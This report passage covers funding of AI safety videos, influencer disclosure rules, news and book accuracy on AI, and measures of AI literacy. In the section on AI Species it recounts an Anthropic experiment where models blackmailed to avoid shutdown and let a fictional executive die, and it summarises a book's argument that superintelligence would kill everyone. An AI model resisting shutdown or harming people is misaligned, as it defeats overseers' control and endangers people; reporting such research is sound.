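| Channel | Estimated cost | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | Total spending, confirmed by the channel |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | About ten years of videos, extrapolated from three years of grants |
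| Cognitive Revolution | $750,000 | Two years of a podcast that earned about $500,000 |
| AI Species | $200,000 | All videos, with half the sum for the creator's time |
| AI in Context | $126,000 | One video |

These numbers are rough. One creator on the list replied that the estimated viewing time for his short videos was off by a factor of ten, and that the estimate for FLI's podcast included views of unrelated films.

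Critics of these groups say that wealthy donors have manufactured public fear of AI, and some add that the resulting regulation would favour Anthropic. One such donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. He also funds Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and Abramovitch and Chen found $2.8 million in grants from the foundation to Rational Animations. But this connection doesn't establish that the videos serve Anthropic, and some of the activists want Anthropic's work stopped. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and became a critic of its safety practices, has nearly the opposite complaint, that many people in AI safety are too close to the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

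Creators don't always share their sponsor's view. Green told the Post that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing arguments seriously. A writer at fromjason.xyz objects that Green ended the SciShow episode by recommending ControlAI, which had paid for it. Unlike a mattress company sponsoring a video about volcanoes, ControlAI had a stake in what the presenter said.

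### Labelled as an advertisement, but by whom?

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects creators to disclose any connection to a seller that might affect how viewers judge a recommendation, including free products and trips as well as money. The disclosure has to be hard to miss. A plain "ad" at the start of a caption can be enough, but a hashtag at the bottom of a long one is not.

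Labelling a video "ad" works fairly well for products, because viewers can guess who paid for a video praising Microsoft's Copilot. The label is less useful on a video of a woman worrying about China while she cooks, because nothing in it suggests who paid. IBTimes UK reports that some creators' posts for Build American AI carried the label without making clear where the money came from.

Even when a post names its payer, viewers may not learn who supplied the money. The one labelled post in the Midas Project's collection mentioned Build American AI, but few viewers would know the name, and the group's donors can stay anonymous. FLI requires the creators it funds to disclose its support in a way that suits the platform. US law also lets FLI keep its donors private, although it has named the largest, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin.

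Political messages also face weaker rules. The Federal Trade Commission's powers concern commerce, and a video about competition with China doesn't sell anything. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, does not require influencers to label posts that a campaign paid for, and its rules are even less relevant to a video that mentions no candidate. Much of what Build American AI commissioned may therefore have been legal without a label. By contrast, the European Union's political advertising law has since October 2025 required paid messages designed to influence elections or legislation to carry labels that identify the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor.

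Creators often ignore even the simpler rules on products. In 2024 the European Commission published a check of 576 influencers by national consumer authorities. It found that 97% posted commercial content, but only one in five consistently disclosed it. By this measure, an influencer who forgot once counts the same as one who never discloses. In a 2021 review, the UK's Advertising Standards Authority instead examined more than 24,000 individual Instagram Stories by 122 influencers. Nearly a quarter of the Stories were advertising, and 35% of those were clearly labelled.

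Disclosure seems to be rarest where creators are paid through tracked links. Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty (2018), in *Endorsements on Social Media*, searched about half a million YouTube videos and 2.1 million Pinterest posts for links that pay the creator when somebody buys something. Only about a tenth of the videos and posts with such links disclosed the arrangement. Urban Legend's links work in a similar way, and most of the influencers in the Midas Project's investigation didn't disclose the arrangement either, as one would expect from ordinary marketing.

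None of these audits was about AI. They all relied on auditors to recognise advertisements, so they will have missed the paid posts that looked most like sincere opinion.

### Celebrities and open letters

Influencers who aren't paid to talk about AI can still have a stake in it. In October 2025 Jimmy Donaldson, who runs YouTube's most popular channel as MrBeast, wondered what AI video would do to people who make videos for a living and called these "scary times". Fortune (2025) noted that Donaldson's charity had a partnership with a company whose AI tool diagnoses throat infections from a smartphone photo. Creators have reason to be ambivalent about AI, since it is both a tool and a competitor for them. In a 2024 survey of 620 Instagram influencers, more than 80% used AI tools in their work, and 45% thought the technology would make it harder for human creators to stand out.

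Insiders who aren't famous can also reach a large audience. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, posted on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. The post had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, complained that it left readers frightened with no idea what to do. That is a fair criticism of the post as advice, but it doesn't address whether Coxon was right about what AI developers believe, which a survey of them could check.

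Celebrities who have taken a public position on AI have mostly done so by signing statements. In October 2025 FLI published a statement of about thirty words calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan, the actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Stephen Fry, the musician will.i.am, the entrepreneurs Richard Branson and Steve Wozniak, and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed.

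Signing did not commit anyone to a view on how likely a catastrophe is, or to a ban on the chatbots people already use. People could sign because they feared extinction, feared unemployment or disliked technology companies. A headline such as "Prince Harry warns of AI doom" would therefore overstate what his signature shows. Similarly, the Post wrote that new supporters of a later declaration did not necessarily share the AI safety movement's worst fears. That declaration included principles such as keeping humans in charge, and both Beck and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders supported it.

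The statement on Anthropic of 18 November 2026 was narrower and more hostile. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, organised it shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads FLI. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

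These signatories were mostly known for research or work in technology rather than entertainment. They also disagreed about AI, since some were safety researchers and others wanted faster development. Whether a company is "safe" depends on the standard used, so no survey could fairly mark someone wrong for agreeing or disagreeing with the statement. One of the organisers' supporting claims, that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause development, is easier to check.

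### Views are not beliefs

X counts a view when a post appears on somebody's screen, and it can count the same person more than once. TechRadar's figure of 14 million for the audience of the Urban Legend campaigns is a count of followers, many of whom would never have seen the posts. Even people who watch a whole video may remember little of it or disagree with it.

ControlAI's videos show that more views don't always lead to more action. In May 2025 a small YouTube channel, Siliconversations, published *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*. The trick was to email one's political representatives using a tool that ControlAI had built. According to *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, the video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. A far more polished collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had 1.4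 million views but apparently led to many fewer emails. The Siliconversations video spent its whole length asking viewers to write. It may also have attracted people who were already worried, so the number of emails doesn't measure how many people changed their minds.

The argument over whether donors bought the public's fear of AI has the same problem. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's hostility, and the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt describes the movement as directed from the top. The blogger Matthew Adelstein told Fortune (2025) that most people's fears differ from the donors', and that they worry much more about cheating, bias and losing their jobs than about extinction. Research by the Seismic Foundation, itself an AI safety group, supports Adelstein, since the public ranked existential risk lowest among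 the concerns they were asked about.

If the funded videos had created the public's fears, we would expect people to fear what the videos were about. In 2025 this was a good argument against the claim that the videos caused those fears. It is weaker now because FLI and the Frame Fellowship also pay for content about work and automation, so a rise in worry about jobs could come from the videos, the labour market or both.

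### How accurate are the videos?

Nobody seems to have published a study that checks a representative sample of AI videos on TikTok or YouTube for accuracy. The closest study, *Seeing ChatGPT Through Students' Eyes* (Haensch, Ball and colleagues, 2023), analyzed the subject matter of the 100 most popular English-language TikTok videos tagged #chatgpt in February 2023, which had more than 250 million views in total. Most promoted ChatGPT for tasks such as writing essays or code, and many discussed how to fool software that detects AI text. The study found none about the false statements ChatGPT generates. That omission could lead viewers to trust the tool too much even if every video was accurate, but the sample is small and dates from ChatGPT's first few months.

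Medical researchers have already done the kind of study that is missing for AI. *TikTok and Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (Yeung, Ng and Abi-Jaoude, 2022) classified 52% of the 100 most popular TikTok videos about the condition as misleading. A similar study of AI videos would be harder because the facts change quickly and many claims are forecasts, but reviewers could still check claims about how chatbots work or what happened in a particular experiment.

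Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. The new word had a basis in the research. In one deliberately contrived simulation, Anthropic's researchers gave models the chance to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved a fictional executive's life, and many did. Viewers may come away from the video understanding this, but people who see only the title might conclude that a chatbot has killed someone.

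Sponsors have little reason to commission such a study, since they mostly want to know what their money bought. Abramovitch and Chen's formula for comparing AI safety channels multiplies the number of minutes people watched by scores for how important the audience is, how well the video conveys its intended message and how closely that message matches the evaluator's own values, then divides by the cost. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, written by a creator, had listed accuracy as a criterion, but the formula has no separate term for it. A video could therefore score highly for conveying a false message well, as long as the evaluator believed that message.

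## How accurately do news reports and popular books describe AI?

Researchers have studied news coverage of AI far more closely than AI videos, but they have rarely checked whether it is accurate. Most studies record what articles are about, whom they quote and whether their tone is hopeful or worried. This shows what readers hear about AI but not whether it is true, because an article that quotes six independent critics may still get several facts wrong.

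### Who gets quoted

The best-known count, *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018), analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on an industry product, announcement or initiative, and 33% of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice academia's share, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. The study concluded that journalists often amplified companies' self-interested claims and treated AI mainly as a private commercial matter. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics and discrimination.

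News outlets reasonably report product launches, but launch-day stories usually appear before anyone outside the company has used the product much, so the company's own description may be the only one available. Reporters have to work with material like Google's 2023 video of Gemini responding as someone draws a duck.

More recent work suggests that journalists still quote many people from the industry. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. The newspaper also tended to call company staff "AI experts", while one article called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley an "outside expert". The British study counted distinct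 sources across six outlets, whereas Barakat counted people quoted in one American newspaper, so the two figures do not show that industry's share has doubled since 2018.

Barakat also complains that the articles used "chatbot" 180 times but "large language model" and "natural language processing" fewer than 20 times. This criticism is weaker, because using the technical terms more often would make them more familiar to readers but wouldn't help readers understand the systems unless the articles explained what they mean.

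An article's choice of sources is related to its tone. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had trained coders read 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. The coders recorded whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion. University researchers describing their own system counted as having a stake.

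| Whom the article cited | Articles | Mostly positive | Mostly negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake, or no source at all | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The table doesn't show whether company sources make coverage more positive or whether journalists writing positive stories are more likely to seek out company sources. A journalist who wants to describe a promising tool will call the people who built it, while one who is investigating a harm will look for politicians and former employees. Tone also varied by newspaper, with 58% of Wall Street Journal articles mostly positive, compared with 29% of those in the Washington Post.

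Journalists can also supply the criticism themselves. Of the New York Times articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% were still mostly negative, compared with 7% at the Wall Street Journal. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, likewise found that journalists provided much of the context in Swiss, German, British and American coverage from November 2020 to November 2022. Business people and scientists were prominent in that coverage, which focused more on progress and the economy than on ethics.

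### A darker tone

News coverage of AI surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and much of it expressed worry. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a thematic analysis of that year's reporting, suggests that established American outlets had moved beyond their early optimism. Their fears included disinformation, lost jobs, biased algorithms and human extinction.

However, American news is negative about many subjects, not only AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They used two language models to classify each article's tone and identify its moral, meaning the lesson a reader would take from it. About 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the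 other regions. But among North American articles that turned up in the same searches and weren't really about AI, a higher share, 41%, were negative.

North American articles were also more likely to carry a cautionary moral, by 15 percentage points. The gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman took tone into account. Most of the extra caution is therefore associated with more negative reporting in general, and a smaller part seems specific to AI. The regional comparison is limited because most people in China and the Middle East don't read English-language newspapers, and because the two models often chose different keywords for the same moral.

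Journalists who worry about AI don't necessarily describe it more accurately, and they may still accept a company's view of the future. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. The study found less hype than critics of the press had assumed, but it also found a recurring assumption that AI would transform society whatever anyone did, even if nobody could say how. João Magalhães, who co-wrote the study, argues that this assumption served the big technology companies because it left little room for people who wanted to refuse the technology.

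The assumption that AI is inevitable is a forecast, and parts of it are already doubtful. Illinois, for example, has banned AI from acting as a therapist, so governments can at least refuse particular uses. But with so many companies and countries developing AI, nobody can say with confidence that governments could refuse it altogether.

Critical coverage can also keep the companies at the centre of the story. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by CARMA, a firm that sells media monitoring, reports that journalists now present AI companies as custodians of risk rather than innovators. Readers of such stories would hear more about danger than British readers did in 2018, but the stories would still be about what OpenAI had done that week. In that sense the industry still sets much of the agenda, though it has less control over the tone. There is little evidence for this from the past two years,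 because even the academic studies published in 2026 mostly analyse articles from 2024 or earlier.

### "Hitting a wall"

Journalists do not always hype AI, as coverage from the year before ChatGPT shows especially clearly. Vicsek and colleagues found more disappointment than hype in the three newspapers they studied. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and only five of the 208 raised the possibility of massive job losses. Terms such as "superintelligence" rarely appeared, and usually only when someone was criticising them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that researchers thought it was "time to reset expectations". A few commentators suggested that AI was entering another "winter", the field's name for a period of disappointment after earlier enthusiasm.

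In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the sceptical case in an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Deep learning is the technique behind large language models. Marcus suggested that the gains from building bigger models might already be shrinking, and argued that AI would need to combine deep learning with older methods that manipulate symbols using explicit rules.

ChatGPT came out less than nine months later. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who took the essay's title to mean that AI would make little further progress was badly wrong, and was already wrong within a year.

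Marcus's narrower points have held up better. One of his main complaints in the essay was unreliability, and in 2025 popular chatbots were still inventing titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation. Some of the later progress came from methods other than making models bigger, such as having them write out intermediate steps. The Riemann proof used Lean, which checks each step by explicit rules and so resembles the combination Marcus had recommended. A defender could say that developers did hit a wall and found a way around it. That supports his argument about method, but not the forecast that most readers would have taken from the title.

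The Wall Street Journal's sentence was probably accurate as reporting, since researchers did say that expectations needed resetting. But it could still have given readers a mistaken idea of what was coming.

### What health coverage leaves out

Omissions can also mislead readers. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how five channels presented the use of large language models in health. They found 62,783 English-language items from December 2022 to December 2024 that contained both a health term and a language-model term. Many were irrelevant, such as complaints about people "abusing" ChatGPT to write essays. A language model filtered these out, leaving 21,773. A model then recorded whether each item mentioned various risks and whether it explained how language models differ from older tools such as search engines.

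| Channel | Items | Median length in words | Explained how the models generate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2,254 | 898 | under 3% |
| Research press releases | 634 | 742 | under 3% |
| YouTube | 3,559 | 3,228 | 31.0% |
| TikTok | 3,272 | 228 | 0.2% |
| Reddit | 12,054 | 297 | 1.1% |

YouTube's lead is partly due to length. The typical YouTube transcript was 14 times as long as the typical TikTok one, so it had many more chances to include an explanation. The YouTube sample also contained many lectures and tutorials. But length can't fully explain the differences, because news articles were about four times as long as TikTok transcripts and still almost never explained the mechanism. The automatic labelling was imperfect, but it would have to be very inaccurate for the true share of news articles that explain the mechanism to be large.

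The 31% does not measure the share of YouTube videos that got the explanation right, because the researchers did not grade the explanations for accuracy. They also counted remarks that a model has no real understanding of its content, a claim that experts dispute.

News did much better on risks. About 79% of news items and 76% of YouTube videos mentioned problems with the quality of information, such as invented citations or biased answers. Most described isolated incidents, though. A reader might learn that ChatGPT had made up a medical reference without learning why it does so, or which references to check first. That reader could still believe that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, and conclude that the database has a few bad entries.

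TikTok videos and Reddit posts mentioned risks less often than the other channels did, and they focused more on uses where a mistake could be serious. About 27% of the TikTok videos and 31% of the Reddit posts discussed AI for mental health therapy, and more than a fifth on each platform discussed it as an emotional companion. Only 3.3% of the TikTok videos mentioned that AI might damage relationships of care, such as those between patients and the people who treat them.

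Zhou and colleagues also tested the common complaint that people constantly write about AI as if it were human. Their method hides the name of the AI in a sentence and has a language model estimate which pronouns would fit the gap. If "he" or "she" fits better than "it", the sentence gets a positive score for anthropomorphic language, and if "it" fits better the score is negative:

score = log (probability of a human pronoun ÷ probability of a non-human pronoun)

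In all five channels, the middle half of the scores fell below zero, so most items treated the AI as a thing. Scores ranged most widely on TikTok and Reddit, where some items made the AI sound very human. One post, for example, described a "ChatGPT therapist" that knew what was on the writer's mind.

This counts against the idea that anthropomorphic language is everywhere, at least in writing about health, but such language is still common enough to be a recognisable style. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) identified "Human-Like" as one of the recurring ways 240 British news articles from 2023 presented generative AI. An average can also hide the sentences that matter most, since readers may remember one vivid story about a chatbot that "cares" longer than twenty plain ones. And a score based on pronouns may miss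 the use of ambiguous technical terms such as "reasoning", which LaCroix and colleagues call glosslighting.

### A thousandfold error

Books have more room than news articles to explain how AI works and where it comes from, but their mistakes can last longer because printed copies can't be corrected. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a bestseller about OpenAI published in May 2025, gave many readers their first detailed account of the industry's use of land, labour and water. It also contained a figure that was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

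The figure concerned a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a district of about 88,000 people in Santiago, Chile. Google stated in its environmental filing that the centre could use 169 litres of drinking water per second. Hao wrote that this was more than a thousand times what the district's whole population consumed. WIRED (2025) reported that Andy Masley, who runs an organisation in Washington devoted to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), challenged the number in November.

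An endnote in *Empire of AI* gave the residents' water consumption in 2019 as 5,097,946 litres. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, Masley (2025) started by dividing this among 88,000 people and 365 days, a check that any reader could have made. The result was less than a glass of water per person per day for drinking, cooking and washing. Masley suspected that the figure was in cubic metres, each equal to a thousand litres. Hao (2025) confirmed this and traced the error to a Chilean government document that had labelled cubic metres as litres.

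| | As first printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre, if it drew 169 litres per second all year | 5.33 billion litres | 5.33 billion litres |
| Residents of Cerrillos in 2019 | 5.10 million litres | 5.10 billion litres |
| Data centre compared with residents | 1,045 times as much | 1.045 times as much |
| Implied use per resident per day | 0.16 litres | 159 litres |

The corrected sentence reads that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". Hao took full responsibility and accepted that checking the document's numbers would have caught the mistake. She also deserves some credit for printing the calculation in an endnote, because Masley could not have found the error without it.

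The two still disagree about which comparison is fair. According to Masley, 169 litres per second was the most the data centre would be allowed to take, and companies usually ask for more than they need. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had a similar limit and used about a fifth of it. At that rate, the Cerrillos site would have used about a fifth as much water as the district's residents. Masley also prefers to compare the site with the whole local water system, which serves about 650,000 people and their businesses, and estimates that the site would have raised demand by 3%. At the full limit, the increase would have been about 10%.

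Hao replies that there is no agreed discount to apply to an unbuilt data centre, and that companies sometimes ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon in Spain to raise the limit for three existing data centres by 48%. Both positions are reasonable, since the limit is what a community would be agreeing to, while actual use elsewhere is a better guide to what would probably happen. Masley's headline claim that the book was off by a factor of 4,500 combines the undisputed 1,000-fold error with this disputed discount.

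Hao's second correction was to a claim that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, made in a passage that stressed drinking water. The figure came from a study by researchers at the University of California, Riverside, and was a projection of water *withdrawal*, meaning water taken from a source. Power plants take in a lot of water for cooling and return most of it. The study projected that consumption, meaning water that evaporates, would be 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, or about 9% of the amount withdrawn. The new wording refers to "use" and makes clear that some of the water goes to generating electricity.

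Much of the book's argument about Cerrillos still holds after the correction. Google had proposed to draw on a public drinking-water supply during a long drought, and residents had good reason to ask how much it would take. But the corrected text no longer supports the impression that a single building would need far more water than everyone living around it. Hao made the correction in December, after the book had been on sale for seven months and after repeating the comparison in an interview with Tech Policy Press. "A thousand times the whole town" is easier to remember than "169 litres per second", and many people who heard the original comparison will never see the correction.

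### Two books that cannot both be right

An error in units is easier to correct than a book's main argument. Two popular books from 2025 make nearly opposite claims about how powerful AI is. In *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to the label "AI", as Bender does in her encyclopedia article, and argue that chatbots produce text without understanding it. They regard predictions of AI catastrophe as another kind of hype that distracts people from existing harms, such as employers using the technology to make jobs worse.

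Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would pursue goals of its own and kill everyone. They reason that developers train models instead of designing them piece by piece, and so cannot reliably choose what goals a model ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt.

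Nobody can yet verify or refute either book's central claim, but readers can check some of the claims each book relies on. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. That alone doesn't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and the book's critics mostly dispute the steps in between. Bender and Hanna's objection to the label "AI" is sound for many products, though less so for the leading chatbots.

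Readers can also draw false conclusions that go beyond the books' arguments. After reading *The AI Con*, someone might conclude that a text generator could never contribute to new mathematics, which is false as of November 2026. A reader of the other book might wrongly conclude that scientists agree extinction is nearly certain. The 2023 statement that Hinton and Bengio signed described extinction as a risk to reduce and did not estimate its likelihood.

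## How can a survey tell knowing the words from understanding the system?

Anyone who follows AI news soon recognises terms such as "large language model". To find out whether people also understand these systems, researchers have to ask questions that people can't answer just by knowing the words. The methods below are ordered roughly from easiest to most demanding.

### "How much have you heard?"

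Exposure is the easiest thing to ask about. In 2023 Northeastern University asked 1,001 Americans, "How much have you heard or read about AI?" About 38% said "a lot" and 59% said "a little". The question is quick to answer, and it identifies people who have heard about AI even if they don't use it. Only 31% of the respondents had ever used a text generator such as ChatGPT. But the question doesn't show what people heard, and someone who has seen fifty advertisements could truthfully answer "a lot".

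In the same survey, 68% of respondents agreed that they understood how AI works, based on media reports, but 64% did not know which version of ChatGPT was the latest. At least 32% therefore said they understood AI and didn't know the version. That is weak evidence that they misjudged their understanding, because a mechanic can understand engines without knowing the name of this year's model, and someone who reads product news could name the latest ChatGPT with no idea how it works.

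### Terms that do not exist

People sometimes say they have heard of things that don't exist. Researchers measuring awareness of effective altruism asked about "globally neutral advocacy", a phrase they had made up, and more than 12% of people claimed to have heard of it. Psychologists call this overclaiming, and they call the made-up item a foil. Some respondents may have wanted to seem knowledgeable, but others probably made an honest mistake, since all three words are familiar and a meaning is easy to guess.

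A survey about AI might ask, "Which of these terms have you heard of: token, fine-tuning, hallucination, context ballast?" The last one is a foil, invented here as an example. Researchers can then compare how often each person claims real terms with how often the same person claims foils. Suppose a survey lists ten real terms and five foils:

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Real terms claimed | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
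| Normal score of that rate | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Foils claimed | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Normal score of that rate | 0.25 | −0.84 |
| Difference between the scores | 0.59 | 1.09 |

A normal score converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 80% becomes 0.84 because 80% of the curve lies below that point. Subtracting the foil score from the real-term score measures how well a person separates real terms from invented ones. Person B claims to know fewer words than Person A but is better at telling which ones exist. The average of the two scores measures the tendency to say yes to anything, and it is 0.55 for A and −0.29 for B.

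With so few foils, a single answer can change the comparison. If A had claimed two foils instead of three, A's result would also have been 1.09. If someone claims no foils, their 0% rate has no finite normal score, so researchers usually adjust the counts slightly before converting them. These measures work better with more foils or when averaged over many people.

Foils can work for technical vocabulary. The 2012 round of PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, asked pupils how well they knew a list of mathematical terms that included the invented "declarative fraction". Foils are harder to use for AI because its vocabulary changes so quickly. Northeastern's question about ChatGPT included GPT-6 as one of the wrong answers when the latest version was GPT-4, and 3% chose it. GPT-6 worked somewhat like a foil, although people choosing from a list may only be guessing. An invented version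 number stops being a foil once a company uses it for a real product.

Even a perfect result on such a list only establishes vocabulary familiarity. Person B might recognise "token" and have no idea what it means.

### Rating oneself

Self-rated AI literacy scales ask people how much they know or can do. One of the main ones, the Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy (SNAIL), has 31 items on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application, according to *Beyond Tool Adoption* (2026). Its developers wrote a set of statements and asked experts which were relevant, as *Medical students' AI literacy and attitudes towards AI* describes. They then had a large group of non-experts rate themselves on the statements, and used the pattern of answers to group the statements into the three areas and remove redundant ones.

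*MAILS* (Carolus, Koch and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Meta AI Literacy Scale, which has 34 statements, such as "I know the most important concepts of the topic 'artificial intelligence'". People rate themselves on each from 0 (the ability is hardly present) to 10 (almost perfect). Some statements are about handling frustration with AI or keeping up with new applications, which a knowledge test would normally leave out.

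Carolus and colleagues preferred self-ratings because psychological theories of planned behaviour hold that people's sense of their own ability affects whether they try something, whatever their actual ability. An employer who wants to know which staff will take up a new AI tool may therefore learn more from self-ratings than from a test. But the ratings are misleading as a measure of knowledge. A beginner who has picked up a few terms may choose 8, while an engineer who knows how much there is to learn may choose 5.

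Self-ratings also change meaning over time. Carolus and colleagues surveyed 300 German-speaking adults in early November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. The survey's statements still make sense today, which is a practical advantage over a test whose answers go out of date. But a person who chose 7 for "I can distinguish if I interact with an AI" in 2022 was probably picturing a much less capable system.

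Researchers rely heavily on self-ratings of AI knowledge. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys of doctors and medical trainees. Of the 76 studies that assessed knowledge of AI, 66 used self-ratings and only 10 used questions with right answers. Jones reviewed 39 studies of university students and also found mostly self-reports and few objective tests. Hwang and colleagues estimate that 19.6% of doctors and trainees have high knowledge of AI, but they made no separate estimate for the studies that used tests, so the figure may largely measure how much respondents say they know.

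### Multiple-choice tests

Tested AI literacy is the number of questions about AI that a person answers correctly. *What do university students know about Artificial Intelligence?* (Hornberger, Bewersdorff and Nerdel, 2023) introduced one of the best-known tests, which has 30 multiple-choice questions and a sorting task. Hornberger and colleagues assessed 1,465 students in Germany, the UK and the US for *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students*. They have also published a short version of the test, AILIT-S.

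Jin and colleagues introduced the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test in *GLAT* (2024) to cover systems that produce text and images. They wrote 25 questions, tried them on 200 students, and dropped five that didn't separate strong students from weak ones well. In one of the 20 they kept, students choose the best description of a large language model: it summarises web content, predicts the next word from the words before it, translates text into several languages at once, or fills in templates. Only 27% of the trial group answered correctly, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

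A question like this can detect false beliefs that self-ratings would miss. But its correct answer is the phrase about predicting the next word, so a student who had heard that phrase in a video the day before would answer correctly whether or not they understood the system.

Some other GLAT questions have different problems. One is about an LLM's ability to summarise the latest financial trends in real time, and one of the answer options is that its data may be out of date. That is true of a model working alone, but many chatbots can now search the web. Another question is "Should we impose restrictions on the outputs of generative AI technologies?", with two reasons for yes and two for no as the options. The test scores a political opinion as knowledge here, whichever answer it counts as correct.

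Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, object that parts of GLAT may measure whether people know the jargon, such as "tokenization" or "retrieval-augmented generation" (supplying a model with relevant documents to use in its answer). They wrote a test for teachers in Taiwan set in realistic situations. In one question, teachers choose which of four tasks related to a video game best suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. The correct answer is brainstorming new character designs, and one wrong answer is making an organised list of the characters' abilities. This comes closer to testing understanding, though a teacher who had never heard of temperature settings would still have to guess.

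Guessing affects every multiple-choice score. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) used GLAT with a corrected score. The standard correction is:

corrected score = right answers − wrong answers ÷ (number of options − 1)

Someone who knows the answers to 8 of GLAT's 20 four-option questions and guesses blindly on the other 12 can expect to guess 3 correctly, for a total of 11 right and 9 wrong. The corrected score is 11 − 9 ÷ 3 = 8, the number of answers the person knew.

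The correction underestimates how much misinformed people know. Imagine someone else who also knows 8 answers but holds a false belief on each of the other 12 questions. This person gets 8 right and 12 wrong, for a corrected score of 8 − 12 ÷ 3 = 4. The formula treats the false beliefs as unlucky guesses and deducts marks for lucky guesses that never happened. The score also doesn't show that false beliefs were the cause, because someone who simply knew less could also score 4.

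Online tests also depend on people not looking up the answers. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, asked participants not to use the internet and got their consent to record when they switched to another browser tab. Recording tab switches would not catch someone who asked a chatbot on a phone.

### Self-ratings hardly predict test scores

When Carolus and colleagues published MAILS, they wrote that the most important next step was to check it against tests or other outside evidence. Carolus and Wienrich, another member of that team, later worked with Markus on AICOS, a 51-question test. They gave AICOS and a short version of MAILS to 514 German speakers. The correlation between the two was 0.04, on a scale where 1 means that scores on both rise together perfectly and 0 means no such relationship.

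| Study | Participants | Correlation between self-rated and tested AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Markus and colleagues | 514 German speakers | 0.04 |
| Das and colleagues | 212 new engineering students in the US | 0.07 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan | 0.07 to 0.24 |

*Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy* (Das, Thompson and Bego, 2026) used 11 questions from GLAT. Zhang and colleagues report a range of correlations because they compared several parts of a test with several parts of a self-rating. Even at the highest correlation, 0.24, differences in self-ratings account for only about 6% of the differences in test scores.

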